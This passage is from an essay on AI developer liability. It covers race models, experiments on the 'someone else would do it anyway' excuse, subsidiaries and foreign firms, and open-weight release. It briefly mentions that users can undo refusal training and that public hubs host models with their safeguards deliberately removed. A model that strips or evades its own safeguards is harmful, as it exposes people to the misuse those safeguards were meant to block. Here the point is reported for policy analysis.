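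*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) combines a shared prize with liability. Each of two players must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI or let the other do so first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision, because a player that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system fails. Players may then deploy even when they expect to lose by it, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region".

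This result depends on Tan's strong assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of failure, so waiting does not reduce the danger. That is the most extreme version of "they would build it anyway". In the two-firm game, by contrast, if A slows down while B races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 2 to 1.55 per cent. Fear of a shared catastrophe would then give A a small reason to go slowly.

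Private liability changes the decision in Tan's model because only the player that deploys has to pay. The liability must reach twice what each player would lose in the catastrophe to ensure that a player deploys only when the two would gain overall. Tan accepts that nobody could put up enough money to cover a global catastrophe, and thinks liability is more useful for disasters that are severe but survivable. A player might accept even a large liability in exchange for total dominance, so Tan would also guarantee the loser a share of the prize.

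The two-firm game supports combining liability with prize-sharing, because the firms need to share less of the prize when liability works better. With full liability, each firm does better by going slowly, whatever its rival does, if the loser gets at least 29 per cent of the prize. If courts can collect only $1 trillion, the loser has to get about 48 per cent, nearly an equal split.

Tan would also require developers to post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. A penalty that is sure to be imposed can deter as well as much larger damages that depend on a rare event. Suppose a racing firm could not get the certificate, and courts could still collect at most $1 trillion after a catastrophe. If the winner were sure to forfeit $383 billion for having raced, both firms would go slowly. That is about a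 sixtieth of the $23.5 trillion that damages alone would have to reach, and the winner could pay it out of the prize. But such a forfeit is a fine for breaking a safety rule, so it supports the case for safety rules at least as much as the case for liability.

### Limited money and optimistic developers

Liability can fail even without a race. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a single developer that decides how far its new AI system should depart from existing ones. A more novel system is more useful, but its harm to society is harder to predict. If the developer is liable for all the harm, it makes the choice that is best for society. If the law limits the developer's losses, the developer doesn't take full account of the worst outcomes, and liability alone no longer leads to that choice. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even then, combining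 liability with compulsory tests on a small group of users comes close to the best result, provided the tests are cheap.

In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic than the public about the harm, and that a regulator can't observe what they believe. Taxes based on the harm then fail to produce the right amount of testing and the right release decisions, even if the regulator waits to see how much harm occurs. They recommend that the regulator decide whether a system needs a limited trial, and then use the results to allow or forbid a wider release. Damages have the same weakness. If A and B both thought the risks were a fifth of their true size, damages would have to be five times as large, or about $87 trillion, for mutual caution to be stable.

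A developer may also be able to pass the cost of liability to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines a provider that sells access to its model to other firms. Making the provider liable can raise or lower investment in safety, depending on the kind of harm. In one case, investment and profits stay the same and the provider charges higher access fees. The two-firm game does not include this possibility because it has no customers.

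### What the two-firm game leaves out

The most obvious omission is that a catastrophe could also destroy the winner's $1 trillion prize. Both thresholds would then fall by $1 trillion, to about $16.4 trillion and $22.5 trillion, but the result would not change. Less liability than these figures might deter executives who feared for their own lives, but a firm that cared only about money would still race.

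The game also leaves out any benefit to society from getting powerful AI sooner, such as earlier medical treatments, which would make racing less wasteful than it appears. It leaves out harm from the loser's system, although developers that come second usually release their models too. It assumes that firms calculate their expected payoffs and act on them, whereas experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) test how people behave when taking risks costs them money.

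A more important simplification is that A and B play only once. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If A and B faced the same choice repeatedly, each could go slowly until the other raced, and then race for ever. With full liability, this would work as long as each firm valued a dollar in the next round at 53 cents or more today. If courts could collect only $1 trillion, the figure would be 96 cents, because the firms would gain so little by slowing down together. With no liability, it could not work for firms that cared only about money. Liability could therefore help to sustain cooperation in a long race even where it would fail in a single contest, provided that each firm could see what the other was doing.

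Knowing what a rival is doing can also be dangerous. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both players are far from the finish, but a player that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. It gives evaluators a reason to report whether a developer follows its safety rules without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough.

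The most important assumption is that going slowly against a racing rival cuts a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, but it doesn't estimate how much. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that late entrants to a market often do better than the first. If that were true of frontier AI, full liability could be enough to deter racing.

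In Gan's model, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. By that rough measure, the two-firm game assumes that going slowly delays a firm by about 11 months. If the delay were about four months or less, a slow firm would keep at least a 42 per cent chance of winning, and full liability would make both firms go slowly. So liability could work if developers could cut the risk from 2 to 0.5 per cent in about four months and could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. But Gan's figure comes from the model's assumptions, and a real estimate would need evidence of how many customers a developer loses for each month it falls behind.

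## How people and developers behave when someone else would do it

The race models mostly assume that developers care only about their own payoffs. People also dislike causing harm, and some will give up money to avoid it. The claim that a rival would do the same thing anyway weakens this motive. Economists call this claim the replacement excuse, and several have measured how many people act on it.

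### Killing a mouse for €10

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to have a healthy mouse killed. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. The choices were real. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were laboratory surplus and would otherwise all have died.

Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent chose to kill a mouse for money. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, each with eight mice. Anyone who chose to kill received €10, and one such choice was enough to kill all eight mice. Nobody knew what the others had chosen. In these groups, 58.6 per cent of people chose to kill. Every group included at least one of them, so all the mice died.

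Someone who refused gave up €10 for certain but saved the mice only if the other seven people refused too. Suppose a woman deciding alone would want at least €40 to have eight mice killed. In a group, she would refuse the €10 only if she thought there was at least a 25 per cent chance that everyone else would refuse. Otherwise she would take the money, although she dislikes the killing as much as before.

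Participants' choices fitted this account. The more likely they thought refusing was to save the mice, the less likely they were to kill. Falk and colleagues found little sign that participants had persuaded themselves refusing was pointless in order to justify taking the money. In a later experiment, 87 observers with no stake in the choice gave much the same estimates as the people making it.

If anything, participants overestimated the chance that everyone else would refuse. A quarter of them put it above 35 per cent, but given how often people actually refused, it was about 0.2 per cent. Falk and colleagues calculate that if participants had known this, almost all of those who weighed up consequences would have killed. But a minority didn't decide by consequences, and 18 per cent of those certain that refusing would achieve nothing still refused.

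The rise from 46.0 to 58.6 per cent is only just statistically significant, but the later experiment found a larger increase. Participants could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, having learned that somebody had destroyed their donation, the figure rose to 70.8 per cent, while it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

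The excuse was nearly always true in these groups, because refusing almost never changed the outcome. Restraint by one AI developer may achieve more. In the two-firm game, a firm that slowed down alone achieved 30 per cent of the reduction in harm that both could achieve together. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people act on the excuse when they believe it, but they don't show whether AI developers are right to believe it.

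### When somebody has already gone ahead

Developers usually know what their rivals have released. Falk and colleagues came closer to this situation by having another 240 people make the charity choice one after another, in groups of eight. Each person knew how many earlier members of their group had kept the money.

| Situation, first round | Share who kept the money |
|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 40% |
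| Going first in a group | 43% |
| Anywhere in the order, donation still intact | 32% |
| Anywhere in the order, donation already destroyed | 95% |

People who went first behaved much like people who decided alone, and those who found the donation intact mostly left it alone. Once somebody had destroyed it, almost everyone after them kept the money. Only two of the 30 donations remained intact.

Seventeen of the 30 people who went first gave up their €10, but for 15 of them doing so achieved nothing. In the second round, 77 per cent of those who went first kept the money. Falk and colleagues suggest that some had hoped to set an example and were disappointed. Amodei expresses a similar hope when he says that careful developers lead others to be careful too.

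His hope is more reasonable in a small industry. In a group of eight, a donation had to survive seven more decisions after the first, but in a group of three it would have to survive only two. If 68 per cent of people left an intact donation alone, as they did here, it would survive both decisions 46 per cent of the time. But a single developer can release a dangerous model, and the others may then see little point in holding back.

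### Markets or repetition

An older experiment with the same mice, reported in *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), is weak evidence about the replacement excuse, though it is often taken to show that markets themselves corrupt people. Pairs of traders bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed, so either trader could save it by refusing. Over ten rounds, 72.2 per cent of sellers accepted €10 or less at least once, compared with the 46.0 per cent of people who took €10 when deciding alone.

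Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called Falk and Szech's conclusion about markets "unfounded". Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, later pointed out that the traders had ten chances to accept the money, while the people deciding alone had only one. In their new experiment with 666 people in Zurich, taking the money cancelled a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share of people willing to accept 10 francs or less.

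| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The number of rounds made a large difference, but the market made almost none. Part of the difference arose because Bartling and colleagues put anyone with even one lapse in ten rounds in the larger group. When they instead classified people by their typical choice over the ten rounds, the figure was about 57 per cent with or without a market, still well above 41 per cent.

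This matters for developers because they make release decisions repeatedly. A company that would usually hold back a dangerous model could still release one eventually, and a single release may be enough to cause a disaster.

### Whether disapproval stops people

Social disapproval might stop people from using the excuse that someone else would do it. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) studied whether people behave more selfishly when somebody else could take the same opportunity. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish choice, but were more inclined to be selfish where there was no such norm. They are more cautious in the published version, saying only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

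Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm was not enough. Five buyers and five sellers traded, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. The first trades were quite profitable, but the last ones left the buyer and seller only €0.20 to share.

In two versions of the market, each person could make only a limited number of trades, so a trader who refused one reduced the total number of trades. When the limit was one trade, 16 per cent of participants tried to make trades that earned them very little and did comparatively large harm. When the limit was three, 32 per cent did. In a third version, any trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could make any trade that one person refused. In that version, 83 per cent tried to make such trades.

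Participants stopped obeying the norm against trading, though they considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets. This was not due to a few unscrupulous traders, because people with middling moral views behaved just as badly in a market of their own. Traders also traded more when Ziegler and colleagues led them to expect more competition.

These results are hard to reconcile with Bartling and Özdemir's. Competition may explain the difference by making a norm harder to follow, since a scrupulous trader repeatedly watches others take the profit. If so, Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to an AI race, in which a developer that holds back can see its customers leave.

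A norm may also weaken once people start making the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 people in Germany to choose between options such as a train from Munich to Paris and a flight that was €25 cheaper but emitted far more carbon. Some people's choices had real consequences, either a payment to themselves or a donation to a climate charity. In the preliminary results, reading that somebody else might take the seat made participants more likely to choose the cheap, polluting options. It also made them think such choices were more common and changed their views of what was socially acceptable.

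Reading that the seat might otherwise stay empty had an even larger effect. A developer that has spent billions of dollars training a model could use both excuses, because if it holds the model back, a rival may serve its customers and the money will seem wasted.

### What damages could add

None of these experiments made people pay for the harm they did. Liability could add a reason to refrain that does not depend on what everyone else does. If anyone who took the €10 in the mouse experiment had to pay €12 in damages, they would lose €2 whether or not the other seven people refused.

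If they could avoid paying damages by showing that somebody else in the group would have killed the mice anyway, they would pay only when all seven others had refused, which would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time. Their expected damages would fall from €12 to less than 3 cents, so taking the money would be profitable again.

This is the substitute-model defence on a small scale. If a court accepted that defence, damages would depend on the same belief that weakens conscience, namely that someone else would do it anyway. Neither damages nor conscience would then deter developers where all of them are careless.

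### Executives who make the excuse

Some executives say they reason in the same way as the students, although deciding whether to release an AI model is very different from choosing between €10 and a mouse. In the remarks that Friedman quotes, Elon Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to "make Terminator real", until he decided that they were coming anyway. He said that "you can either be a spectator or a participant" and that he would "rather be a participant".

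Musk presents this as a change in what he believed about other people, not in how much he worried about the danger. The excuse worked the same way in the mouse experiment. But he is explaining his own conduct afterwards, and he also had commercial reasons to join the race, so his statement is better evidence that executives find the excuse respectable than that it changed his mind.

People in other industries say similar things. Falk and colleagues quote Boris Johnson, who argued as a British minister in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries would quickly take its place. They also quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who went to prison for helping to hide the company's losses. He said that if he had refused, Enron would have found somebody else, but added, "that doesn't excuse it".

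Fastow's remark also applies to employees of AI companies. One safety researcher who resigns may be easy to replace, as Joe Benton's former colleagues fear, but a company that stops developing frontier models takes its computing power and research team out of the race. The excuse that someone else would do it is usually more accurate for an employee than for the company. A chief executive who assumes the company is as replaceable as one employee will underestimate how much its restraint could achieve.

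### A safety standard that follows the competition

A company can also write the excuse that someone else would do it into its safety policy, by making its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Such a policy is attractive in a race, but it can loosen standards across the industry even if every company follows its policy honestly.

Suppose developers A and B both have models that refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Each has promised that each new model it releases will be "comparable" to its rival's latest, by which it means no more than two percentage points worse. A releases a model that refuses 93 per cent. B follows with one that refuses 91 per cent, then A with 89 per cent and B with 87 per cent. B's latest model lets through 13 per cent of dangerous requests, up from 5 per cent at the start, and neither company has broken its promise.

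A stricter promise, to be at least as safe as the rival, would stop this slide. But if a third developer with no policy at all released a model that refused only 60 per cent, A and B could both drop to its level. A fixed minimum would prevent this, although the company that kept to it might lose business. Nathan Calvin has complained that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, which suggests that such promises are hard to keep in a race.

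How liability applies to this slide depends on the rule. Under strict liability, A would pay for the additional harm its weaker model caused, whatever its policy allowed, as long as courts rejected the substitute-model defence. Under negligence, A could point out that its safeguards were as good as anyone's. The judges in *The T.J. Hooper* rejected that argument from the tugboat owners, but a jury that sees every developer refusing 87 per cent of dangerous requests may doubt that reasonable care requires 95. Victims could use records of what the companies' earlier models refused to show that the companies had once done better.

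## Whether liability moves dangerous work to foreign or thinly funded firms

A company that expects to pay for accidents can take more care, or it can hand the dangerous work to a firm with less to lose. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Pesticide dust covered the factory floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes stopped the traffic outside. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected the money, because by then the company was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) uses the case to introduce the question of how often liability shifts dangerous work to firms with less to lose.

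The company in the earlier example could do the same. Suppose it has plenty of money but releases its model through a subsidiary that has only $10 million, and that victims can't collect from the parent. The table shows the lowest combined cost of precautions and expected damages under each arrangement.

| | Company releases the model itself | Subsidiary releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $13m, with precautions | $1.5m, without precautions |
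| Negligence | $3m, with precautions | $1.5m, without precautions |

The subsidiary skips the precautions under either rule, but using a subsidiary saves the company $11.5 million under strict liability and only $1.5 million under negligence. The more a solvent company would have to pay under a rule, the more it gains by moving the work to a subsidiary. This is a problem for people who want strict liability for AI.

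### Small firms and poor subsidiaries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a shift of dangerous work to small firms in industries whose workers might fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. A small firm could do the work, pay out its profits and close before anyone sued. Using a regression on American data from 1967 to 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. This doesn't show that the newcomers were trying to avoid lawsuits, because liability also raises established firms' costs, and newcomers may take the business those firms no longer want.

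Alberini and Austin counted injuries from chemical spills in each American state from 1987 to 1995, when many states were adopting strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt it. After allowing for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced injuries, by about half on one estimate and by only about 10 per cent over five years on another. Before this adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it.

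They also found a pattern that fits the table above. In strict-liability states, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, injuries were associated with the larger plants instead. Perhaps strict liability had pushed dangerous processes into small firms. But a plant with few employees may belong to a rich company, and a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* says more cautiously in its abstract that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

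The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Before then, some federal appeals courts made parent companies pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. The Supreme Court held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in regions where the decision changed the law with plants in regions where parents already had this protection. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at the plants whose parents gained protection.

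Akey and Appel found no sign that these plants were producing more. The plants did make 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, and the effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay. So the liability shield made existing subsidiaries less careful, even if no work moved. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* associates each additional layer of corporate hierarchy with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. That is a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have other reasons for adding layers.

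### What happened when Texas asked for proof of insurance

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas producers to carry a bond, a kind of insurance that pays for environmental damage if the producer can't. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the sudden change to measure how many firms had been relying on bankruptcy. The table shows the share of established producers that left the industry each year, by size. (The smallest fifth had revenues below about $27,000 a year, and the largest fifth had more than $1 million.)

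| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule hardly affected the largest firms and drove out many of the smallest. The small producers that remained reduced their output by about 5 per cent. Departing firms left 65 per cent fewer orphan wells (wells with nobody left to seal them) for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent, or by 51 per cent when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

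Insurers in Texas based premiums partly on a driller's safety record, and according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of their production went to larger firms with better records. Contrary to what people fear from liability, dangerous work moved towards firms that could pay for the harm they caused, because Texas let drillers stay in business only if they could pay.

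The problem did not go away entirely. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Wells that earned little were the most likely to change owners, and they tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that idle wells that had changed owners were 5 percentage points less likely to be sealed five years later. Some of these sales made sense, since a small operator with low costs can keep an old well going for longer. But an owner has the most to gain from selling a well to a poor company when the well's remaining revenue is less than the cost of sealing it. An AI developer might have the same incentive to sell an old model that earns little and could still hurt somebody.

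### Companies that stopped selling

Liability sometimes stops dangerous work instead of moving it. Makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine suits in total between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American makers withdrew, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured children without requiring proof of fault.

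Makers of light aircraft also blamed liability for their industry's decline. American companies delivered about 17,800 private and business aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and resumed after Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Deliveries rose again but stayed far below their 1978 level, so liability was probably only part of the cause. Planes last for decades, so manufacturers could be sued over old planes and also had to compete with them for sales. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off.

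The most useful of these cases for AI involves suppliers. Patients sued DuPont over jaw implants that contained its Teflon after Vitek, the company that made the implants, went bankrupt. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) reprints a January 1993 letter in which DuPont told its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. The increase in suppliers' liability risk sharply reduced innovation in implants but had no significant effect on patents for the polymers. DuPont sold its materials to many industries, so it could stop supplying implant makers at little cost.

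A frontier developer that sells access to its model is in a similar position. If a start-up builds a medical assistant on the model, injures patients and goes bankrupt, the patients will seek compensation from the developer. The developer might respond by monitoring such start-ups more closely or requiring them to carry insurance. It might also stop serving medical start-ups, including the careful ones. Weil argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the innovation's risks exceed its expected benefits, and that governments should subsidise work whose benefits go mostly to the public. DuPont's case shows why the subsidy matters, since a supplier that earns a few dollars from an implant may face the whole cost if the implant fails.

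This sort of chill seems to be limited to the kind of product that draws the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over one kind of medical device, both the defendants and their competitors introduced fewer new devices of that kind. They found no decline in other kinds of device or in patenting. If AI follows the same pattern, lawsuits over autonomous agents might delay the next agent without slowing the research behind it much.

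In the United States, a federal agency has to approve a vaccine, an aircraft design or a high-risk implant before anyone can sell it, so when a careful maker withdrew, a reckless one couldn't take its place without approval. Most AI models need no such approval, so a developer that withdraws may well leave its customers to a more reckless competitor.

### What ties an AI developer down

All these studies compare firms inside the United States. None measures how often liability makes companies move abroad, or how much business they lose to foreign rivals because of it, so the evidence on thinly funded firms is far better than the evidence on foreign ones.

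Liability probably won't drive frontier developers abroad. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, scarce chips and a lot of capital, and the US government restricts exports of the best chips. More importantly, moving the data centre would do little to reduce a developer's liability. Unlike a rule about training, which applies where the training happens, tort liability depends mainly on whom the model injures and whether a court can reach the developer. If OpenAI trained its next model in Norway and the model injured someone in Ohio, the victim could still sue OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters. To escape American liability, a developer would have to move its headquarters, incorporation and assets, and probably give up its American customers. Few companies would do that to avoid damages they may never have to pay.

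A subsidiary would be much easier to set up, but it would not protect the parent very well if the parent had trained the model. Even after *Bestfoods*, parents remain liable for what they do themselves, and a victim could argue that the parent trained the model carelessly. Courts can also disregard the separation between two companies if one is an underfunded front for the other. The danger is greater if a new law puts strict liability only on whoever sells or deploys a model, because a parent could then hand that job to a company with $10 million. Legislators could avoid this by making the developer liable as well.

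Small independent firms are harder to deal with. A start-up can rent computers for a few weeks, adapt somebody else's model and sell the result, and it needs no data centre of its own. It has little to lose in court and could move to another country in an afternoon. Its supplier is the obvious place to apply pressure, as long as the supplier can cut it off. (A start-up that has downloaded a freely published model has no such supplier.)

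### When an American court can hear the case

A court can order a foreign developer to pay only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over that defendant. A state court normally has this authority over a company based elsewhere only if the company has deliberately done business in the state and the lawsuit arises from or relates to that business.

In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held six to three that a New Jersey worker could not use his state's courts to sue the English manufacturer of a metal-shearing machine that had injured his hand. The manufacturer had wanted to sell to Americans generally, but it sold through an independent distributor in Ohio, and no more than four of its machines had ended up in New Jersey.

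Ten years later, *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) made it easier for victims to sue where they were injured. Ford argued that it could not be sued in Montana and Minnesota over crashes there, because it had first sold the cars in other states. The justices unanimously disagreed. The Court found a sufficient connection because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states.

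A Chinese developer that advertises in Texas and sells subscriptions to thousands of Texans looks like Ford. If a criminal in another state used its chatbot to attack a Texan hospital, the hospital could argue that the developer serves the same product to Texans every day. A developer that sells only to a reseller in Singapore with a handful of Texan customers looks more like the English manufacturer. Many cases will fall in between. In *Nicastro* the six justices in the majority disagreed on their reasons, and two of them declined to settle how to treat a company that sells to the whole world from a website.

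Congress could remove much of the uncertainty about whether American courts can hear suits against foreign AI developers. When a foreign company lacks enough contact with any one state to be sued there, federal courts can consider its dealings with the whole country, but only for claims under federal law. Most tort claims arise under state law. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Constitution gives Congress more room than the states to bring foreign defendants before American courts. A federal right to sue AI developers could therefore allow federal courts to reach firms that state courts could not.

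### Winning and not being paid

A judgment is worth only what the victim can collect. In 2020 Missouri sued China over the coronavirus pandemic. A federal appeals court threw out most of the case but allowed a claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. China did not take part, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. Missouri promised to seize Chinese assets, but the award remains uncollected.

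Foreign developers are easier to collect from than the case suggests, because American courts give special protection to a foreign state's property but not to a private company's. If a Chinese developer has an American bank account or is owed money by American customers, a court can order that money paid to its victims. But a developer that keeps its staff, computers and cash in China may have very little in the United States to seize. China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments. Chinese courts have occasionally enforced American ones, starting with a California award in 2017, but a large award against a leading AI company would be much harder to enforce there.

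A foreign developer might still pay damages voluntarily, because refusing would mean abandoning its American business. It would have reason to pay up to roughly the value of its American assets plus what that business is worth to it. In the earlier example, this total would have to be at least $60 million for strict liability to make the $3 million of precautions worthwhile, but only $20 million under negligence. So American courts may have some influence over a foreign developer that earns a lot in America, but almost none over one that earns nothing there.

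A rival that courts can't reach still has the cost advantage described earlier. How much business it would win from this advantage depends on how many customers would trust a firm they can't sue, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI.

### Paying before entry

The simplest remedy is to require foreign developers to appoint a local agent, which makes them easier to sue but doesn't ensure they can pay damages. The European Union already requires most providers of general-purpose models based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the Union before they sell there. Under a similar rule in the United States, victims could deliver a lawsuit to an office in Delaware, for example, instead of waiting months for a foreign ministry to pass it on. A state might also make foreign developers agree to its courts' jurisdiction when they register to do business. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern*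 (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that required this of companies from other states, but the vote was five to four and the decision left some doubts open.

Requiring proof of insurance secures money for claims against both thinly funded and foreign firms. Shipping has both problems, since many shipowners put each vessel in its own company and register it in a country with light rules. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, most large ships need proof that someone will pay for a spill before they can use American ports. Claimants can pursue that guarantor directly, so the owner's location and wealth matter much less.

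A requirement to carry $60 million of cover would be just enough to make the precautions worthwhile for the subsidiary with $10 million under strict liability, if the insurer could check for them and set its premium accordingly. The parent would still save something by using the subsidiary if the cover were less than $100 million. Some small developers would leave the market, as small oil producers did in Texas. Trout accepts that liability creates barriers to entry but notes that some scholars expect AI to become a natural monopoly anyway. Even if they are right, the requirement would still harm a careful start-up that can't get insurance.

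AI services don't arrive at a port, so the government would need to check for insurance elsewhere. App stores, payment companies and cloud providers could refuse to deal with uninsured developers. This would protect American developers from uninsured rivals in their home market, but not in Brazil or Indonesia. It also wouldn't help an American attacked by a criminal abroad who used a model never offered in the United States.

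Under a treaty on enforcing judgments, plaintiffs could reach that developer's assets at home. Weil would like such a treaty with China, but it would also oblige American courts to collect Chinese awards from American developers, which Congress might find hard to accept. One model is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the United States signed in 2022 but had not ratified by 2025. Its main rule for injuries and property damage covers a judgment only if the conduct that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. A Chinese developer could argue that the rule doesn't cover an American judgment because it built and ran its model in China.

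The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce damages that don't compensate for actual loss. Japan's Supreme Court had already refused in 1997 to enforce the punitive part of a Californian award. In Weil's drug trial example, a foreign court that took this approach would enforce the patients' $10 million but none of the $2 billion in punitive damages.

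## Whether open-weight release escapes liability

A developer can distance itself from the harm its model does without setting up a subsidiary with few assets or moving abroad. It can publish the model's weights, or parameters, for anyone to download and alter. The developer of such an open-weight model earns little from each use and cannot see who is using it. If somebody gets hurt, the developer can blame whoever altered the model.

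### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It loses these options for good once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Users can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel noted in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosted thousands of models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed. Researchers are working on models that resist tampering and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge, but critics say these methods either make a model less useful or are too easy to get around.

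Suppose the company in the earlier example could earn $20 million by running its model itself, or $12 million by publishing the weights and selling advice to users. If it runs the model, $3 million of precautions cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 15 to 10 per cent, as before. If it publishes the weights, users remove any precautions and the chance stays at 15 per cent. The table shows what the company expects to have left after precautions and damages, assuming that a court applying a negligence rule would find publication careless.

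| | Runs the model itself | Publishes the weights and is liable | Publishes the weights and is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $7m | –$3m | $12m |
| Negligence | $17m | –$3m | $12m |

Liability cannot make the published model safer here, but it can lead the company not to publish. If open-weight releases were exempt, the company would publish under strict liability, because it would have to pay for harm caused by a model it ran itself, however careful it was. Under negligence, a careful company that runs its own model owes nothing, so the exemption would not change its choice. An exemption for open models therefore matters more when the law on closed models is stricter.

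### Whether a free model brings liability

American tort law has no general exemption for things people give away. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the supposed immunity of open-source developers rests on charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. A developer that publishes a dangerous model owes strangers the same reasonable care as one that sells it.

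Product liability is less certain, because it traditionally covers physical goods and courts disagree about software. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI should count as a product because it can cause such large-scale harm. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that product liability may not cover, and prefers negligence partly because it covers them all. Congress could settle part of the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and deployers, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

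Open-weight models usually come with a licence in which the developer disclaims liability. This may stop the person who downloaded the model from suing, but a hospital he attacks with it never accepted the licence. A user's promise to cover the developer's losses would not help much either if the user is an anonymous criminal. The licence may be weak even between developer and user. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* quotes a Linux Foundation executive who doubts that copyright protects anything in model weights. If it doesn't, a copyright licence would have little to control.

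### When somebody has removed the safeguards

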